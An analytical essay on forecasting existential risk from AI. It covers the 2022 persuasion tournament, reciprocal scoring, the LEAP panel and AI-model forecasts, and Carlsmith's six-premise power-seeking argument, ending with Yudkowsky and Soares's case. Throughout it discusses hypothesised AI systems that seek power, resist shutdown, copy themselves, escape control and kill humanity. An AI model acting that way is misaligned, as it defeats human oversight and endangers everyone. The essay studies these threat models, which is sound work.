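In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock runs with Ezra Karger and Josh Rosenberg, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It paid people with very different views of humanity's prospects to argue with each other for about four months. Some people had claimed to have foreseen something like COVID-19, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the organisers could find no systematic record of what experts had thought about such risks, so they set out to make one.

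The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). A summary that Hadshar wrote with the institute swaps these two numbers, but its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the questions about AI, so there cannot have been only 80. About 30 of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in other risks such as nuclear war and disease.

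Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise their answers. In the third stage the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and in the fourth each team saw what the other teams had concluded. Everyone forecast the risk of catastrophe and extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a random selection of shorter-range questions. They wrote more than five million words explaining their forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. The organisers also rewarded accuracy, but for dates after 2030 they needed a way to do this without waiting for the outcome.

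### Estimates by cause

The tournament used the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe and defined extinction as a fall in population to below 5,000. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates for 2100 from Hadshar's summary, and the last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Cause | Global catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
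| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

(The figures for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament, because its funders worried that discussing engineered diseases could spread dangerous ideas.)

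Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. *The Extinction Tournament*, an analysis on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI might hunt down survivors.

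The AI experts gave much higher figures, 12% for a catastrophe caused by AI and 3% for extinction. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at only 0.02%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.0001%. The median expert put the chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%.

Experts were more pessimistic than superforecasters on some questions but not all. The two groups gave almost the same estimate, about 0.004%, for extinction from causes outside human control, for which the geological record provides a base rate. They also largely agreed on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed where there was little or no past record. General outlook may still matter in those cases, because participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and disease, according to the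 Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

Neither median represents everyone in its field. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. Three superforecasters also told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and their absence probably raised the superforecasters' median.

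How the question is asked can matter far more than any of this. In a parallel survey of the public, people who had to answer in odds ("one in so many") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, since the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousandth as large as the public's would still change estimates by a factor of a thousand, and nobody had repeated the test on the experts. An estimate such as 0.38% is therefore much less precise than its two significant digits imply.

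Although the two groups disagreed about the size of the risk, both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers.

### Why they did not converge

Reasonable people who respect each other's competence should normally treat each other's forecasts as evidence and move closer together, but few participants in the tournament changed their minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

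The first of these findings is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s will also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The second is harder to dismiss because it is a mistake, though one about people rather than AI.

The format may also have hindered the discussion. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster and one of the more worried participants, thought the organisers had included too many questions and would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the subject by the time it came. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He found many superforecasters convinced that recent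 progress in AI was hype. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they had changed their minds, and they mostly had not.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

The organisers wanted to reward careful thought about 2100 without waiting until then, so they asked participants to predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and scored them on how close they came. This kind of scoring is called intersubjective because it compares a person's judgement with other people's rather than with events. The institute's version is called reciprocal scoring.

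Reciprocal scoring resembles a newspaper competition imagined by the economist John Maynard Keynes, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. In its simplest form, organisers divide good forecasters into two teams, and each team has to predict the other's median answer. If the teams cannot communicate and each expects the other to look for the truth, the best way to predict the other's answer is to look for the truth too. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which people scored this way were as accurate as people scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

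In the tournament, participants who were better at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of every kind of risk. The best fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

Superforecasters scored higher at predicting other participants' forecasts entirely because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, so their higher scores are not good evidence that wiser participants were less worried. Many superforecasters know one another and have discussed forecasts for years, so they may just have known what their friends would say. Scores could also depend on participants' own risk estimates. If everybody assumes other people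 think as they do, a person who believes the risk is 0.4% will predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly, and one who believes it is 20% will miss both groups' medians badly, regardless of which of them is right about AI.

A more basic problem is that intersubjective scores cannot detect an error that everyone shares. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) therefore calls such scores a silver standard and advises treating them "warily, as imperfect proxies" for accuracy. For example, the tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Anyone who predicted that they would say 2.3% would have got a perfect intersubjective score, even though AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

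### The first 38 answers

*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 questions, out of the tournament's 172, that had been resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

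They did much worse on AI. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what AI actually achieved on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

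Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. Multiplying the four gives odds of about 65 to 1 that the experts had the better picture of AI progress, but this overstates the evidence because the results are not independent. Anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have been wrong on all four, so the evidence is probably closer in strength to that from one or two questions. The experts did not foresee most of these outcomes either, giving three of the four at most a one in four chance.

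Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress, and the experts' errors were larger. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In all six of these cases the experts had predicted faster technological change than the superforecasters, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. The experts' advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change.

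Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue, did at least as well as individual forecasters of either kind. Such rules are hard to beat on unlikely events that do not happen and on quantities that change slowly, which many of the questions concerned. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. But a no-change rule can never predict a catastrophe, so its good record on ordinary questions is no reason to rely on it for extinction.

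The institute had hoped to find out whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried about the long-term risks, but the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. This removes one popular argument for the lower estimates, that the people with the best judgement hold them, and it doesn't support the higher estimates either.

The scoring can rule out a strong link between skill at short-range forecasting and either view of extinction, but not a modest one, because 38 questions measure any one person's skill poorly. Suppose half of the variation in accuracy scores is luck, and the true correlation between skill and a person's extinction forecast is 0.2. The observed correlation would then average about 0.2 × √0.5, or 0.14, which could arise by chance among 169 people.

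### Twenty-two people and one disagreement

The tournament covered dozens of subjects. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a narrower exercise, an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were not, nine of whom were superforecasters. The worried group were experts suggested by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Because the institute chose both groups for their disagreement, their median forecasts do not represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general.

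Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. At the start, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.10%. By the end, the worried group's estimate had fallen to 20% and the skeptics' had risen to 0.12%, though many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement did not come mainly from ignorance of the other side's case.

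The participants also searched for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without one.

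Even so, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them. Part of the reason is that consistent forecasters cannot expect new evidence to raise or lower their forecast on average, because if they did, they should have changed it already. If there is a 1% chance that a skeptic's estimate will rise from 0.1% to 1%, it must fall to about 0.09% in the other 99% of cases. A skeptic who thinks an alarming discovery is very unlikely therefore expects to remain a skeptic, even if the discovery would multiply their estimate tenfold.

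The gap had more to do with what would happen after 2030. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450. The skeptics also thought it would be hard for even an advanced AI to kill everyone. They expected harmful goals to be less common in AI systems, and society to respond better to the danger, than the worried group did.

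The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being. The longer period alone cannot explain why the skeptics' figure is so much higher than their 0.12% for the period before 2100. If their 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than twenty times 0.12%. The rest of the difference must come from the broader definition, which includes outcomes that people could survive, or from an expectation that the danger will grow after 2100.

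The disagreement stemmed from different views of what counts as good evidence. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of the results suggested that this might not be a difference in temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue for it, while someone who predicts continuity can point to the record. Another replied that long chains of reasoning about the future have usually been wrong, so this does not make the worried group's argument more reliable. Both points seem right. Having to argue against precedent is not a sign of bias, but an argument with more steps can fail in more places.

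### Experts and AI models in 2026

In 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly once a month for three years. It also surveys superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports early results, in which experts expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies did. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. That is about 6% a year if spread evenly. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving one that year. Alexander gives this as an example of how forecasters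 keep underestimating AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth survey, held between 19 May and 10 June 2026, in which the panel estimated the risk of catastrophe under slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is no more than a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. In September the institute added forecasts by AI models, which it publishes on a dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). The table compares median estimates of the risk of a global catastrophe caused by AI.

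| Who forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts surveyed in 2026 gave a lower figure for 2100 than those surveyed in 2022, although AI had advanced faster in between than either group in the tournament expected. The most likely explanation is that the institute asked different people, since LEAP's panel was much larger and broader than the 30 AI specialists of 2022. Expert estimates of AI risk can evidently change by a factor of two or more depending on which experts are asked, which is a reason to check how a panel was chosen before quoting its median.

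The conditional forecasts are more useful than the overall one because readers can combine them with their own view of AI progress. If the slow and rapid scenarios were the only possibilities, the overall 5% would fit a forecaster who gave the rapid one a 37.5% chance, as 0.375 × 10% + 0.625 × 2% = 5%. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 80% likely, but otherwise trusts the panel, would get 8.4%. This is only a rough guide, because progress might be somewhere in between and the medians of a panel need not combine like one person's forecasts. In the rapid scenario, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 15%, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI.

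The panel also estimated the chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters mostly expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters therefore seem to think AI will probably do serious harm, but doubt that the harm would grow to kill a tenth of humanity. Some of the panel's forecasters gave the reason that smaller disasters would prompt governments to act first.

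The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) reports the median forecast of four leading AI models each week. The models search the web, read sources and give reasons for their answers. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), their estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). When each model assumed faster AI progress over the next six months than it had forecast, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

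The models' record on ordinary questions is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously. In July 2026, one matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test. But their estimates for catastrophe are weak as independent evidence. The four models at the launch came from only two companies and had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of argument about AI risk. A model that searches the web for forecasts of AI catastrophe may well find the institute's own. The models' agreement with the AI experts of 2022 on roughly 12% might reflect those experts' influence as much as fresh reasoning.

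### Whether short-range skill carries over

Superforecasters earned their title by answering questions such as who would win a foreign election, which were usually resolved within two years. Much of their skill lies in finding a good base rate and adjusting it in small steps as news arrives. Judging an argument about an unprecedented event is a different ability. Karger adds that most of the evidence on good forecasting comes from questions whose true probability is between 20% and 80%. Almost nothing is known about whether people who forecast well in that range can also tell 1% from one in a million. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low.

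Not all good forecasters share the superforecasters' low estimates. One commenter on the tournament's results pointed out that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an outstanding record, and the forecasting site Metaculus both put the risk from AI higher than the average superforecaster did. Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% in summer 2023. These are only two examples, chosen by someone whose own estimate is also higher, but they are consistent with the finding that accuracy and worry are uncorrelated.

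Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's medians were roughly a tenth of that or less. In response to the tournament, he lowered his estimate only to between 20% and 25%, largely because McCluskey's account made the superforecasters' arguments sound poor, though the weakness of those arguments would not be evidence for a high estimate.

The superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, so anyone relying on their risk estimates should ask what they would say if AI improved faster. The institute asked them this in a survey after the tournament. Those who replied had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and they raised it to 1% on the assumption that AI could cheaply do all human work by 2070. The experts who replied went from 2% to 6%. Correcting for the superforecasters' slow timelines therefore more than quadruples their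 estimate but still leaves it well below the experts' estimate.

Simulations offer one way to test forecasts of rare events directly. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed in 2022 that forecasters practise on them to get better at estimating probabilities below 1%. According to Alexander, the institute is now testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about the rise of civilisations. Researchers can replay the same saved game many times, or change a single event and see what happens, so they can measure true probabilities in a way that is impossible with real history. However, the game has fixed rules, and the hardest part of forecasting an unprecedented event may be that nobody yet knows what rules govern it.

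The next large group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that will be nine-to-one evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. If he hasn't, the evidence for the superforecasters' view will be much weaker, at less than 1.1 to one. Neither outcome would be much evidence about extinction, because the two groups' forecasts of extinction still differed sixfold when they assumed that such AI would arrive.

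## Joe Carlsmith's estimate by multiplying six probabilities

The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed partly about how far to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. One way to judge such an argument is to give each step a probability and multiply them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this while working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI safety. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A capable AI system with goals its makers did not intend might therefore try to gain power over people and keep it. Unlike fallout from a damaged nuclear reactor, which is hard to clean up but passive, such a system might resist efforts to stop it.

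Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what power over people would let them do. His argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
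| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
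| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% for premise 5 is much higher than Carlsmith's probability that AI will disempower humanity, because it applies only to a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage. He thought such a world would be in serious trouble, but people might still recover control. Accidents at nuclear power stations, for example, led some countries to build fewer of them.

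Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't meet one of the premises, such as when someone builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. According to the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah used his own probabilities in the argument before looking at Carlsmith's and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%.

### How much the total depends on each step

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities, and raising the last to 100%, gives a total of 12.7%. Subtracting ten points from all six gives 1.6%. Sensible people could easily disagree by ten points on any of these questions, and the two totals differ about eightfold. Treating the first two premises as certain and keeping the other four probabilities gives 9.9%.

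Adding premises also lowers the total. Two more at 80% each would cut Carlsmith's estimate to 3.3%. But adding a premise that governments fail to shut the systems down in time would count the same doubt twice, because premise 5 already covers that possibility.

In Carlsmith's own tests, low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and with what he happened to be thinking about. He admitted that the premises were too loosely worded for a prediction market, but thought that rough numbers would help people find where they disagreed. (In autumn 2026 critics disputed whether such numbers mean anything at all.)

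The argument is more useful for showing what an extreme forecaster has to believe. The six probabilities would have to average about 22% to produce the 0.01% that LeCun once gave as an upper limit, and more than 98% to produce 90%.

Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that most people's intuitions about uncertain chains like this one mislead them, because one low probability is enough to make the whole product low. If each of six probabilities is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others, the average product is 1.6%, but about two times in three the product is below 0.1%. Worlds with very little risk may therefore be more common than the average suggests. This is no reason to lower the forecast, because someone who can't tell which world they live in should still say 1.6%.

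### Why Carlsmith raised his estimate

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his total to more than 10%, though he did not publish new figures for the six premises. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) explains that he had noticed that a total risk of 5%, given a 65% chance of the systems arriving, implied a risk of only about 8% once they did. He expected to be far more scared than that when faced with machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion.

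Expecting to be more afraid later is doubtful evidence of risk. People who are afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and Carlsmith agrees that they should not raise their estimates before boarding. He trusts his own future judgement about AI more because he will have seen more of it by then. That is reasonable only if he would be afraid because of what the machines can do, and not just because they are vivid.

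His argument works better as a test of consistency, since forecasters should not expect new evidence to raise their estimate on average. So nobody should think there is more than a one in *x* chance that their probability will ever grow *x* times. When Carlsmith's estimate was 5%, he should have thought there was at most a 50% chance that it would ever reach 10%, and it passed 10% in about a year. He accepts that new evidence might have justified the increase, but suspects he "was just wrong". The test also applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone whose estimate is 99.99% should think there is at most about a 1% chance that it will ever drop to 99%.

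### The conjunction fallacy

Multiplying probabilities guards against an error that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1983 and called the conjunction fallacy. They told students about an imaginary woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. In one version, 85% of 142 students thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

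Professional forecasters have also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* relations would be suspended. The first group's average answer was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%, even though the second scenario included the first. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

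A story about AI taking over can mislead in the same way. An account of how the system escapes, whom it bribes and which weapon it builds may be more convincing than the bare claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, but each added detail can only make the account less likely to be true. Carlsmith had a similar doubt about his own argument. It seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions of the future usually turn out wrong.

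### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting a claim into steps can also make a danger look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The forecaster lists many stages, gives each a moderate probability, and ends up with a tiny product. The later probabilities are often too low because the forecaster hasn't really imagined a world in which the earlier stages have happened, or is reluctant to assign 95% to anything. There may also be other routes to the same outcome that skip some stages.

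In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, and suggested that a 50% chance of clearing each would give Trump about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination. Whatever helped a candidate over the first hurdle would probably help with the rest, so the hurdles were not independent. For example, suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance at every hurdle, or weak, with a 10% chance. Beforehand, the candidate has a 50% chance at each hurdle, but clearing the first raises the chance of clearing the second to 82%. The chance beforehand of clearing all six is about 27%, compared with the 1.6% found by multiplying six 50% chances.

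Nate Soares thought Carlsmith had made this mistake. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and he and Yudkowsky later argued that building superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares points out that anyone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will tend towards a final estimate of 1 in 2^*n*. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares's own estimate of the risk was 77% with a three-step version and 69% with all six steps. He took the drop as a sign that he too had not fully corrected for the fallacy.

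Superforecasters working for the forecasting company Good Judgment have also estimated the probabilities of the six premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Soares, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems possible | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 100% |
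| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 90% |
| 4. Damage over $1 trillion | 65% | 25% | 95% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 100% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% | 69% |

All three columns use the same six steps, so the number of steps alone can't explain why the totals differ so much. Premises 3 to 5 account for most of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares. Soares thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would nearly always be able to kill everyone, so there was little chance of a disaster that people would survive and could treat as a warning. He also expected governments to waste any such warning, as he thought they were wasting the one from COVID-19. Carlsmith found the COVID-19 example fairly compelling, but replied that the much smaller disasters at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had changed what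 governments did. He also considered raising his probability for premise 5, because trillion-dollar damage and a total loss of control might go together more often than he had assumed. Raising it from 40% to 60% would bring his total to 7.7%.

Carlsmith did not accept that splitting the argument was itself a mistake. He replied that some claims do require several unlikely things, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he added that leaving a claim whole can hide how much it requires. He also thought that most stories of AI catastrophe involve nearly all of his premises, so the other routes add little risk.

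His version with three premises gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. That is close to the original total, but he deliberately kept the two versions consistent, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

Soares wanted a different check, which multiplies the probabilities of several things needed for *survival*. For example, people might need at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and a competent research culture. At 50%, 75% and 60%, these give humanity a 22.5% chance. Carlsmith correctly objected that people might survive without all three. The example omits other routes to survival, just as an estimate that commits Yudkowsky's fallacy omits routes to catastrophe. A forecaster who gets a 5% chance of catastrophe from one version and a 22.5% chance of survival from the other knows that at least one is badly wrong, because the two should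 add up to 100%.

The superforecasters' answers offer some evidence of how much multiplication can lower an estimate. When Good Judgment asked them for the probability that all six premises were true, their median was 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate steps. The fallacy may not explain the whole gap, since these are group medians. The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it came by then, a 6% chance that out-of-control AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a risk of at least 2.4%, though over a much longer period.

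Yudkowsky later dismissed the 5% in a comment on *Epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*. He wrote that it assumed only an 80% chance that anyone would try to build agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues goals by making plans. Other commenters pointed out that premise 2 concerns strong incentives to build a narrower kind of system, and he accepted the correction. Raising that 80% to 100% would increase the estimate only to 6.4%.

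### Vague terms and one-sided searches

Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts, because a word can change its meaning slightly from one step to the next. If each of the five links between six premises has a 10% chance of containing such a change, the argument has only a 59% chance of being valid, even if every premise is true in some sense. This doubt applies to Soares's numbers as much as to Carlsmith's.

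"Goal-directed" is one such word. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, notes that companies want AI that pursues goals, while the argument for catastrophe depends on AI that would take control of everything to achieve them. She imagines systems that make plans to keep a supermarket profitable but never think of manipulating everybody's brains, because that isn't how they learned to behave. Both kinds of system are goal-directed, but evidence that companies will build the supermarket kind is not evidence that they will build the kind that would take control. Carlsmith tried to avoid this problem by defining his systems carefully and by treating incentives and power-seeking as separate premises. His argument still works only if the kind of planning that makes a system useful also leads it to seek power.

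Sempere also suspects that people have searched harder for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it is not. If so, a reader will find more good arguments for danger even if the danger is small. A critic replied that the field is old enough for people to have found the important arguments on both sides, and that the thousandth argument matters far less than the tenth. This reply addresses the concern about missing arguments better than the concern about who judges them. Carlsmith acknowledged that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who were already concerned about it. He tried to allow for this in his numbers but found it difficult.

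Grace suggests, though she allows that this may be unfair, that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as overwhelming. For example, they assume that if companies have some incentive to build dangerous AI, nothing can hold them back. *Counterarguments* applies this point to the pressures that make AI systems more goal-directed. These pressures are finite, and nobody has measured how strong they are or how much goal-directedness it would take to cause a disaster. Her objection is strongest against probabilities close to 100%, because the pressures could be too weak to cause a disaster. They could also be strong enough, so the objection gives little support to probabilities close to zero.

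### A chain that ends at 2.76%

In June 2025 a blogger who had just debated AI risk in public assigned probabilities to 11 claims that would each undermine the case for doom, such as that AI will not try to conquer the universe. These probabilities implied a 30.63% chance of doom by 2040. He then reduced this figure to 2.76% by multiplying it by three numbers he called Bayes factors: 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, 0.2 because superforecasters expected humanity to be fine, and 0.6 because AI developers and governments were carrying on.

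The last calculation is wrong because likelihood ratios multiply odds, not probabilities. A probability of 30.63% equals odds of about 0.44 to 1. Multiplying those odds by the product of all three factors, 0.09, gives about 0.04 to 1, a probability of 3.8%. The difference is small here, but his method could never give an answer above 9%, however strong the original argument. If he had started at 99%, the correct calculation would have given about 90%.

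The factor of 0.2 is a bigger problem because it relies on the 0.12% estimate from the 2023 collaboration, which came from skeptics whom the organisers had chosen because they were not worried. Replacing 0.2 with 1, which treats their view as no evidence either way, raises the corrected answer from 3.8% to about 17%. The low total therefore depends more on the weight given to those skeptics than on the 11 claims.

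## Yudkowsky and Soares's case for near-certain extinction

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller published in September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone on Earth, and that this is easy to predict. By superintelligence they mean an AI that outdoes every human at almost every mental task. They don't reach their forecast by multiplying probabilities. They also don't say when somebody will build a superintelligence, which technique will succeed, or exactly how the AI would kill people.

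### Five premises

Adler finds three main claims in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a review with the same title. These are premises 2 to 4 below. Premise 1 is the condition in the title, and premise 5 is a point about engineering that Adler thinks readers underrate.

1. Somebody builds a superintelligence with methods like today's.
2. It ends up with goals that its makers did not intend.
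3. It can achieve those goals best in a world without people.
4. It is able to kill everyone, whatever reasonable precautions people take.
5. Engineers get no second try, because they cannot correct a superintelligence that resists them.

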